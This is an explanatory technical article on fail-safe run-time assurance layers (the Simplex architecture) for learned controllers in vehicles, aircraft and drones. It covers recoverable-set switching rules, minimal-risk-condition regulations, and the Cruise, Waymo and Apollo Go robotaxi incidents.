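# Fail-safe recovery for learned autonomous systems: architecture, verification and the attacks that trigger it

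## What a fail-safe layer is and why learned systems need one

A fail-safe layer is a set of components that monitors a machine's normal controller during operation and takes over when letting it continue would be dangerous. Engineers build these layers around controllers they cannot prove safe beforehand, including the neural networks that steer cars, drones and robots. This approach is called run-time assurance.

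Anti-lock brakes are a small example of a fail-safe layer, which consists of a monitor, a switch and a fallback. The driver is the primary controller, the component that normally acts, and sets the brake pressure with the pedal. The monitor, made up of wheel-speed sensors and a small computer, decides from measurements whether to intervene. When it detects that a wheel is slowing too sharply and is about to skid, valves interrupt the driver's steady pressure and the system pumps the brake until the wheel grips again. The valves are the switch, and the pumping routine is the fallback. The pumping routine cannot drive the car and does not need to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference in capability between the primary controller and the fallback as fundamental to the design. In a learned system, a trained component replaces the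 driver as the primary controller.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger example from military aviation. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), then less than two years in service on these jets, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller was a human, but the system would have worked the same way if it had been a faulty neural network.

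### Errors of the monitor, failures of the system

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to detect an imminent breach of safety. A false alarm is a detection of danger when none is imminent. It leads to an unnecessary activation, which is a switch to the fallback when the primary controller would have been safe. Which error is worse depends on the machine. For lift doors, a miss is worse, because closing on a passenger is more serious than reopening for nobody. For Auto GCAS, false alarms were also a serious problem. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who said during its development that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, which would leave them with no protection when a real collision was imminent.

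Engineers also classify whole systems by what they do after a fault. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without unacceptable risk, and usually stops doing its job. A fail-operational system keeps working, and a fail-degraded system keeps working at reduced capability. Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found no definition of the three terms in ISO 26262, a central safety standard for vehicle electronics, or in many of the research papers that use them. Some authors call a car fail-operational if it continues its journey at full function, while others require only that it keep enough function to reach a safe stop. Two suppliers could therefore both promise "fail-operational" steering but deliver systems that behave quite differently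 after a fault.

It also matters whether these terms describe a component or the whole system. A computer that shuts itself down when it detects an error is fail-silent, which may be fine for a conveyor belt but does not help an aircraft in flight. If a vehicle depends on a fallback to reach its safe state, the fallback must keep working after the primary controller fails, so the vehicle is fail-safe only because that part of it is fail-operational.

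### Simplex, a design for upgrading software

The design goes back to the problem of changing control software in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found that a minor change to the control software would raise yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had brought the whole process down, at a cost of thousands of dollars.

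The standard protection at the time was replication, in which several computers run the same program and the system follows the majority. This guards against a broken computer but not against design errors, because every copy contains them. It also produces what Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the majority outvotes them, but upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the new version has a bug.

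Their answer, the Simplex architecture, drops the requirement that redundant controllers agree. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both satisfy the same safety requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. The checks therefore apply to the state of the system being controlled, and a new controller stays in control while that system remains within limits. To demonstrate this, they balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller constantly corrects it, and invited the audience to insert arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that the control could get better but not worse. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) later applied the scheme to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

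The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which already had a long service record. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) concludes that the normal controller should keep the aircraft inside the region where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

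### Why learned controllers revived it

Sha and colleagues expected engineers in factories to relax the run-time checks on a new software component as its risk fell, but with neural networks the distrust has become permanent. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) treats them as untrustworthy by definition, for reasons that go beyond wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs. Small malicious changes to an image can mislead a network. The hardware that speeds it up delivers results after variable delays, which is dangerous in a control loop. The large body of software around it gives an attacker many ways in. The paper's design puts the network and the safety functions on one chip, in two strictly isolated domains. It handled faults of the learned component on a pendulum and a small rover, but both are laboratory machines, and engineers have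 to design a new switching rule for each system.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) examines how far learned components fall short in physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. The committee study reflects the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. It compares an accuracy of 97.0 percent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap. Its chair, George Pappas, said that machine-learning researchers "may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent" (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

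The 97.0 percent is a 2019 model's accuracy per image, whereas safety figures usually count failures per hour of operation. Commercial aviation defines an extremely improbable event as one in a billion flight hours. Lala and Harper, surveying computers for safety-critical uses, give a range from about one failure in ten thousand hours to one in ten billion, depending on whether the use is military or civil. The two kinds of figure can't be compared directly, because a mislabelled image need not cause an accident, but the gap is very large on any reasonable conversion. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a network with a thousandth of the 2019 model's error rate would still mislabel about one picture every hour.

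Proof could in principle provide assurance that accuracy doesn't, but the National Academies committee judged verification methods for neural networks to be "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. Researchers test the best methods on small sets of small images, and the computation needed for precise analysis grows exponentially with network size. The methods also typically prove only that a network's answer stays the same when the pixels change slightly, and a change in the weather often can't be described that way.

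The committee's research agenda has ten items. Four concern training: tools for specifying and collecting data, benchmark data sets for safety-critical tasks, learning algorithms that still work when conditions change, and ways to detect when a network relies on accidental correlations, such as recognising bears by the snow behind them. One asks for methods of explaining predictions that work at scale. Two concern how to represent uncertainty for complex predictions and how to calibrate it, so that predictions made with 99 percent confidence are right 99 times in 100. The remaining three are verification, evaluation of whole systems across their life, and metrics for particular tasks. The work on uncertainty is the most directly relevant to fail-safe layers, because a monitor could act on a network's uncertainty estimates if they were reliable. The committee also found that machine-learning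 research had largely not addressed resilience, the ability to perform or recover under conditions nobody predicted.

The committee said engineers must design systems that reach the required failure rate even when the individual components cannot. Frueh reports that Thomas Dietterich, a committee member, told a webinar that designs must detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup, which is the approach Simplex took thirty years earlier. Hobbs and colleagues point out that because the layer makes no assumptions about the primary controller's inner workings, developers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the safety verification. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) lists later designs based on Simplex, including Neural Simplex, for a neural-network controller, and Distributed Simplex, in which each machine in a group runs its own safeguard.

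### The argument and its premises

Sha explains the reasoning with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have a slow sorting routine that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast routine rearrange the list, but a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item. The same component then checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the check fails, or the fast routine runs out of time, the slow routine sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, whatever the fast routine does.

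Applied to a machine, the argument runs as follows.

1. The fallback keeps the system safe from every state in which the monitor may call on it. Damage or wear can defeat this, because a fallback designed for an intact machine may not be able to control a broken one.
2. The monitor calls on the fallback in time. A monitor that waits for visible harm is too late, since a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has hit nothing yet and no brake can stop it.
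3. The monitor's measurements are true. A sensor can break, an attacker can feed it false signals, and a learned detector makes mistakes of its own.
4. Monitor, switch and fallback all work as specified. A programming error in any of them can leave the machine unprotected, and identical spare copies contain the identical error.

Therefore nobody needs to verify the primary controller.

The premises hold almost by construction for the sorting program, because the slow routine can start from any arrangement of the list, a failed attempt does no damage, and the check reads the list itself. None of these conditions holds for a moving vehicle. It cannot go back to where it was before the bad command, and the latest safe moment to switch has to be worked out mathematically for the particular vehicle and its fallback.

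Sha and colleagues assumed that the controller can observe the state of the plant, a premise that deserves more scrutiny than it got in the early work. The assumption is harmless for a pendulum, because a sensor can read the angle directly. But a self-driving car may detect a pedestrian only through a neural network, and the monitor can then inherit the weakness it is meant to guard against. The National Academies committee made this point about detectors that check whether a car is still in the conditions it was designed for. If such a detector uses learned vision to look for fog, its errors also threaten safety. An early case involved nine model cars and a camera in a university laboratory. The cars sometimes collided, and Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008) traced this partly to unreliable position estimates. In her redesign, the vision system also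 output a confidence level for each position, and other components stopped any car whose location was uncertain. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also applies the Simplex design to perception, following its predecessor, Perception Simplex.

Adding more safeguards protects against faults in the layer's own construction only if the safeguards fail independently. These faults are easy to underestimate when that condition is overlooked. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering, cites work that identifies software faults common to every identical copy as the main concern in the digital controls of nuclear plants. When one event disables several safeguards at once, it is called a common-cause failure, and the established defence is to build the safeguards differently from one another.

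Formally, a correct layer guarantees safety whatever the primary controller does, but most practitioners would accept only a weaker conclusion. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller, because the accident rate depends on both. If the primary controller creates a dangerous situation λ times an hour, and the layer fails in a fraction q of those situations, the accident rate is λ × q. They give the reliability of Auto GCAS as 98 percent. Suppose that a layer of that quality fails in 2 emergencies out of 100, so that q is 0.02. To reach one accident in a billion hours, the primary controller could then cause an emergency only once in twenty million hours, and someone would have to show that it meets that figure. This calculation is also optimistic, because it treats q as the same in every emergency, and fog may blind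 both the network and the monitor.

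## The safe state: where a system goes when it cannot continue

The argument for fail-safe layers depends on the fallback being able to bring the system to a safe state and keep it there. Road vehicles usually do this by stopping, on the assumption that a stationary car does no harm. Three incidents involving robotaxis (driverless taxis) between 2023 and 2026 tested that assumption.

### Safe, stopped and finished

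A safe state is one in which a machine can remain without unacceptable risk, even if it is still moving or has not finished its task. A robotaxi that parks in a side street halfway through a trip is in a safe state, although its passenger has yet to arrive. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway would not put it in a safe state, because the next car may hit it.

Road-vehicle rules use a narrower term, the minimal risk condition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines it as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. A vehicle reaches that state through a minimal risk manoeuvre. Despite the word "minimal", the definition only requires the risk to be reduced, not minimised. The first version of *Minimal risk condition* (2020), published in January 2020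 by the British standards body BSI, was stricter and described a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June, the second version required only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that a "minimal risk condition" need not be the least risky one available. He adds that SAE J3016, which defines the term, states that safety is outside its scope. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement that every such stop would have to meet. Without one, stopping in the middle of a junction can qualify as long as it is less dangerous than driving on.

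How safe a stop is also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that in any one minute there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that traffic hits a car standing in a live lane, and a tenth of that chance if the car stands on the hard shoulder. (These figures are invented.) Two hours in the lane then carry a risk of about 1.2 percent, and two hours on the shoulder about 0.12 percent. But driving to the shoulder has a risk of its own, m. Pulling over lowers the total risk only if

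m < (h_lane − h_shoulder) × T,

where h is the risk per minute in each place and T is the number of minutes until somebody deals with the car. For a two-hour wait the right-hand side is about 1.1 percent, so a manoeuvre with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident is well worth making. If help will come within a minute, the right-hand side is 0.009 percent and the car should stay where it is. The fallback therefore has to estimate both m and T, and a simple rule such as "always stop at once" or "always pull over" ignores them.

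An aircraft in flight cannot stop. The F-16's collision-avoidance system leaves the jet level or climbing, which is safe only until the fuel runs out, so a pilot still has to take over and land it. Because an aircraft can remain indefinitely only on the ground, a fallback for a pilotless aircraft must fly well enough to reach a landing site and land there, which is a large part of the original task.

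A small drone can hover, but its battery usually runs out within an hour. Over a crowd, the simplest ways to end the flight are dangerous. If the fallback cuts the motors at 50 metres, the drone hits the ground at about 31 metres a second (110 km/h), ignoring air resistance. A slow vertical descent brings spinning propellers down among people. The drone has to fly to clear ground first, so its fallback must locate both the drone and the people. This is even harder if an attacker is interfering with the drone's navigation.

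### What vehicle rules require

The EU regulation describes the manoeuvre in the most detail. An automated car must begin the manoeuvre when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or when a failure prevents it from driving. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, though it may brake harder after a severe failure. At 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The car must stop "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road, and must signal to passengers and other road users that it is going to stop. It may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone.

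The regulation also allows a remote intervention operator, a person outside the car who may not drive it but may confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may request that the car move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h.

The amending *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Such a car must go directly to the minimal risk condition when it recognises misuse or damage. But it may continue if it only appears to have left its permitted area because of a brief positioning error.

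The UN rules are newer and less specific. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the same technical requirements have two legal forms. Under UN Regulation No. 185, participating countries recognise each other's approvals, while countries write the parallel global technical regulation into their own law. If a car relies on a person to take over and that person does not respond, the car must move to a "mitigated risk condition", the new, weaker term for the minimal risk condition.

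The regulation specifies when a car must reach this condition, but does not prescribe how it gets there or what state it ends up in. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the car would normally end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. Acceptable examples range from stopping in its lane to driving to the nearest parking spot, and these differ greatly in risk. In April 2026, SAE, the engineering society behind J3016, pointed out in *ADS* (2026) that manufacturers have no duty to report a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe stop location, and that the regulation does not define such a location. In a separate proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE held that every car leaving its design conditions must aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not someone aboard can take over. The working group put remote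 assistance on a list of topics for later (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

China's representative told a UN session in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The American position was less settled, and the US Department of Transportation's *Notice and Request for Comment* sought public comment on the UN draft, partly to inform any future domestic action. In the Cruise case described next, the federal government responded to a dangerous manoeuvre through the law on defects and recalls.

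### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

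Cruise's software had two main responses to a collision: stop and stay put, or pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software selected the second.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed why the car moved again after the collision, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. To locate the impact, the software checked its record of nearby objects from the moments before. By then the woman was so close to the car that its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, classed the collision as a side impact and selected the milder response. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then moved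 off a twentieth of a second later with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It was moving to reach the outermost lane, where it already was, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

The manoeuvre ended when a different check detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. This put the system into a degraded mode that stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. A side camera had her legs in view throughout the manoeuvre. Koopman notes that without the wheel check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

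Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The fallback ran as specified, but it relied on a wrong estimate of where the pedestrian was and added to her injuries. The premise that the fallback keeps the system safe failed because the premise that the measurements are true had failed. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

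Exponent worked for Cruise, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the published material shows Cruise in the best light. In its summary, Exponent doubts that the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman cites a figure from the same analysis to argue that braking as soon as the woman entered the lane would have prevented contact. This difference in emphasis concerns the primary controller, but they agree that the car should have stayed where it was instead of moving a second time.

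Waiting for remote help would have caused little delay. In Koopman's timeline, remote staff were connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, when the car had already been dragging the woman for about three seconds. In terms of the inequality above, T was short and m was very large, because a person the car had just struck was missing from its record of the scene. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after any detected collision, and no movement until the position of every pedestrian is clear, including anyone who may be under the car. He speculates that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed the designers towards clearing the road quickly. Cruise did face such criticism, because its cars had repeatedly blocked streets and emergency crews.

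Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software. It estimated that a similar collision that risked serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would be one collision every three and a half months to three years. Cruise reported that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. By the time of the recall, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

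All of this is consistent with the view that stopping is always safe, because the harm came from moving again. But the European regulation does not clearly forbid what the Cruise car did. After an accident, an automated car must aim to stop and then to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. On a literal reading, a car that stops and then pulls over follows that sequence. The requirement to confirm that the vehicle is in a safe state applies to resuming normal operation, which the Cruise car never did. A regulator could object that no place is "the safest possible" if the car has to drag somebody to reach it, but the car's software had no record of anybody underneath.

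### Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also ask a remote employee to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked. A backlog formed, and slow answers added to the congestion. Smith describes pictures of robotaxis that appeared to have stopped in junctions and active lanes, some of them blocking one another.

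The fallback for an uncertain car was to wait for a person, and too many cars did so at once. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars were broken. Before the company published that account, Smith had suggested that the outage might have cut wireless communications, that the cars might have rejected the staff's recommendations, or that the system for sorting and assigning requests might have been inadequate. Waymo's statement confirms that requests arrived faster than staff answered them. It gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from too few people and how much from poor handling of the queue.

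Smith also argues that such a pause affects how the car should be classified. On the SAE scale, a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may depend on a person to take over. If a car waits for assistance in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the more accurate label. A request for help is only an attempt to reach a safe state, so the car's safety depends on where it is waiting until somebody answers.

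As the outage went on, city officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

### The capacity of human help

If c remote staff each need s minutes to check a request, together they clear μ = c/s requests a minute. When requests arrive at a higher rate λ, the backlog after t minutes is (λ − μ)t, and a new request waits (λ − μ)t/μ minutes.

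Twenty staff who each need 30 seconds per check can clear 40 requests a minute (the numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's). If 60 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour, at which point a new request waits 15 minutes. Once the power returns and requests fall to 20 a minute, the staff need another half hour to clear the backlog.

The same staffing looks generous on an ordinary day. In a fleet of 900 cars that each ask for help once an hour, 15 requests arrive a minute, which keeps seven or eight of the twenty people busy. That calculation treats the requests as unrelated, but a blackout makes every car uncertain at once. If each moving car then asks four times an hour, the rate rises to 60 a minute.

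In a real fleet the queue cannot grow without limit, because waiting cars make no new requests. For these 900 cars, it levels off when 300 are waiting, because the other 600 then make 40 requests a minute, exactly what the staff can clear. Each request takes seven and a half minutes, and a third of the fleet is standing in the road at any moment. If gridlock also made the scenes harder to judge and each check took 45 seconds, 500 cars would be waiting, for nearly 19 minutes each.

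An operator can hire more people or reduce the number of requests. Keeping up with 60 requests a minute would take at least 30 staff, and somewhat more because requests arrive unevenly. Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It described its confirmation checks as a precaution from early deployment that no longer matched the size of its fleet. It announced an update that gives the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency protocols and further training for first responders.

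The update relies more on the learned driver at junctions where Waymo had wanted a human check. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that this is reasonable, although Waymo does not report how many of them a person had confirmed. Even if the cars made every crossing without human confirmation and without an accident, 7,000 successes would only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an accident rate above about 1 in 2,300 crossings. A fleet that crosses thousands of dark signals in one day would need a much lower rate. The crossings support the view that many of the checks were unnecessary activations, but they cannot show how often a check prevents a crash.

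### Baidu Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Traffic and transport authorities and Apollo Go staff went to the scene. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) cites media reports of at least 100 affected cars. Police reported no injuries, though online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

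One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, the car played an automated voice message attributing the stop to a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. The journey, which normally takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

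The early accounts do not establish why the cars stopped. Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, and Baidu had given no public explanation when Wang's article appeared. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought that a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a driving software failure because so many cars stopped together. But a faulty software update or command sent to every car could also have stopped them together.

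Whatever the cause, stopping there was a poor fallback. Lu's car was stable and stationary, which met the definition as worded, but it stood in fast traffic with a passenger who could not safely get out. It later drove off the carriageway, which suggests that its steering and brakes still worked. Here m was probably modest and T was very long, so pulling over was the better choice under the inequality, the reverse of the Cruise case. Zhu likewise said that affected cars should ideally be able to pull over to the roadside.

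Neither stopping in place nor clearing the road is therefore always safe. To choose well between them, the fallback must know whether anyone is near the wheels, whether the lane beside it is free and whether help is on its way. It may need learned perception to get this information, which would make it much harder to verify.

### From one car to a fleet

Engineers usually judge a safe state one vehicle at a time. On a street with two lanes in one direction, a single stopped car leaves a lane open, and the risk may be acceptable. If a second car does the same beside it, the two block everything behind them, which may include fire engines, crews sent to retrieve the stopped cars, and other robotaxis trying to reach a place to park. Whether a stop is safe thus depends on how many other vehicles are stopping nearby. Cars with the same software tend to stop for the same reason at the same moment,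 and someone who wanted to block a city could try to trigger those stops.

Operators have a reasonable case for caution, since a car that waits at a dark junction is less likely to kill somebody than one that drives on without enough information. Waymo cites more than 100 million driverless miles and what it calls a record of improving road safety. Nobody was reported hurt in Wuhan. But crash counts leave out delays to ambulances and the work of police and firefighters who deal with stranded cars. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the robotaxi companies.

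One remedy is to give the car enough sensing and computing power to reach the roadside without a network connection, so that a lost link need not leave it in a live lane. After Wuhan, industry analysts told Wang that communication failures should not paralyse a whole fleet, and one called for re-examining redundancy in the onboard systems, the central platform and the links between them. A backup link would need its own power supply and server.

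Operators and cities can also help. Remote staff could first answer the cars in the most dangerous positions, or those whose departure would free several others. Smith notes that this is difficult when the software treats each car as independent. He and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans, drawn up with local officials, that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by the vehicles themselves. An operator can also avoid part of the problem by pausing service early, while its cars can still find somewhere to park. Waymo paused only after its cars had added to the congestion.

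## The recoverable set and the rule for switching

A fallback can bring a machine to a safe state only if it takes over early enough. How early depends on the machine's motion, what the fallback can do and how long the switch takes. Engineers work this out with three nested sets of states. A state is a list of the quantities that determine how the machine will move next, such as its position and speed.

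### Three nested sets

The safe set S contains every state in which no harm is occurring. The recoverable set R contains the states from which the fallback, once in control, can keep the system inside S from then on. The trigger set T contains the states in which the monitor leaves the primary controller in charge, and leaving T triggers the fallback. A sound design requires

T ⊆ R ⊆ S,

which means that every state in T is also in R, and every state in R is also in S. Names vary in the literature: Hobbs and colleagues call S the constraint set and use "safe set" for R.

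For example, a car is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its fallback brakes at 6 m/s². The car is in S until it touches the obstacle. Stopping from speed v at a deceleration b takes v²/2b metres, which here is 400/12 = 33.3 m, so at this speed the car is in R only if the obstacle is at least 33.3 m away. At 20 m it is still in S but no longer in R. If the fallback starts braking there, the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h). A monitor that switched only at the edge of S would do so at the moment of contact, with the car still travelling at 20 m/s.

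In April 2018, an F-16 of the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, was in the gap between R and S for the last few seconds before it crashed. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes how the pilot passed out during a descending half-loop and stopped controlling the jet about 3,500 feet above the ground. He recovered enough to pull back on the stick at 406 feet. According to the F-16's dive recovery procedures, no safe recovery was possible below 2,300 feet at the jet's dive angle. The jet was descending at more than 600 feet a second, so it had left R about three and a half seconds before it hit the ground, although it was undamaged and responding to its controls until impact.

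R depends on the fallback as well as on the machine. If the fallback brakes at 4 m/s², the limit that the EU regulation normally sets for a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car needs 50 m to stop and R shrinks. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some controller could keep the system safe, and R for a particular fallback is usually smaller.

Because the fallback must be able to keep the machine safe indefinitely from any state in R, its manoeuvre has to end in a safe state, which for a spacecraft can be a collision-free orbit. Hobbs and colleagues call a set of such end states a backup set and describe two ways of using it. Engineers can calculate R in advance and store its boundary. This makes the check fast, but the calculation is often intractable for complex machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state while the machine runs, and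 count the state as recoverable if the simulated path stays in S and ends in the backup set. This method copes better with changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

### How delay and error enlarge the margin

With an instantaneous switch, perfect measurements and continuous checking, T could be as large as R. But if half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take hold, and the primary controller accelerates at 2 m/s² in the meantime, the car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 36.75 m, so the monitor must act when the obstacle is 47.0 m away. The calculation assumes acceleration because nobody has verified the primary controller, so the designer has to allow for the worst command it can give.

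Measurement errors add to this distance. If the true distance may be up to e metres shorter than measured, and the true speed up to w faster, the monitor must act at a measured distance of

D = e + (v + w)t + ½at² + (v + w + at)²/2b,

where v is the measured speed, a is the primary controller's greatest acceleration and t is the time from the measurement to the start of braking. The table adds the allowances one at a time, with invented but plausible errors.

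| What the monitor allows for | Distance at which it must act |
|---|---|
| Braking alone | 33.3 m |
| Also 0.5 s to switch, while the car may accelerate | 47.0 m |
| Also errors of 1 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed | 50.0 m |
| Also measurements that are 0.1 s old | 52.9 m |
| Also 0.1 s until the next check | 55.8 m |

Each extra tenth of a second requires another 2.9 m. The car covers only about 2 m in that time, but it may also be gaining speed that the brakes must later remove. The formula covers errors up to a known limit, which an attacker who feeds the monitor false measurements can exceed.

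A larger margin also causes more unnecessary activations. A primary controller that plans to brake at 5 m/s² from 45 m would stop 5 m short of the obstacle, but a monitor that acts at 55.8 m overrides it before braking begins.

### Look-ahead rules

A natural rule for switching is to predict the system's states under the primary controller over the next moments and leave that controller in charge as long as those states lie in S. Some designs simulate a single path, while others compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system could reach in that time, given uncertain measurements and an imperfect model.

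Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that neither version guarantees safety. They note that the flaw was already known but the rules remained popular. Their counterexample has three states: a starting state, a harmless middle state and an unsafe state. In the starting state, the fallback would keep the system where it is, while the primary controller would move it to the middle state. A one-step look-ahead approves that move because the middle state is in S, but from there both controllers lead to the unsafe state.

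The rule has the same flaw in the car example. At 25 m from the obstacle, a one-second look-ahead predicts that the car will still be 4 m away even if it accelerates, so the rule does not trigger the fallback, although the car needs 33.3 m to stop. A longer look-ahead helps, but the length needed increases with speed. With the half-second switch, a look-ahead of 2.1 seconds is just long enough at 20 m/s to trigger the fallback at 47.0 m, but at 40 m/s the car would need 3.7 seconds. In the abstract example, no fixed look-ahead is enough, because adding more doomed states between the middle state and the unsafe one can always delay the harm beyond it.

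Testing the prediction against R instead of S fixes this. When the system is in R, the monitor allows the primary controller's next command if it would keep the system in R. Otherwise the fallback acts, and by the definition of R its command also keeps the system in R. The system therefore never leaves R, and because R lies inside S, it also stays in S. A one-step look-ahead is enough, provided that the system starts in R and the prediction is correct.

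*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to carry out this test. The simplest ignores the proposed command and shrinks R by the furthest the state could move in one time step. A less cautious method simulates the proposed command for one step. If the machine's response is uncertain, the monitor can compute all the states reachable within one step and switch if any lies outside R.

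The choice affects how often the fallback intervenes. If the car's brakes responded instantly and the monitor checked every 0.1 s, the method that ignores the command would switch at 36.0 m, in case the primary controller was about to accelerate. If the primary controller was already applying full braking, a monitor that simulates the command would leave it in charge down to 33.3 m.

All of these tests depend on a model of the machine, and some newer systems learn that model from data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned predictive models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that errors can accumulate along a predicted path, and that a planner searching for the best action can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A one-step test limits how far errors accumulate, but calculating R still requires predicting the fallback's whole manoeuvre.

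### Learning when to switch

Testing against R can be too cautious. In another three-state example from Miller and colleagues, the primary controller alternates between the starting and middle states without ever causing harm, but the fallback would cause harm if it took over in the middle state. The middle state is therefore outside R, and a monitor that tests against R never lets the primary controller act. A similar problem arises when a car approaches an obstacle that its primary controller would steer around, but its fallback can only brake.

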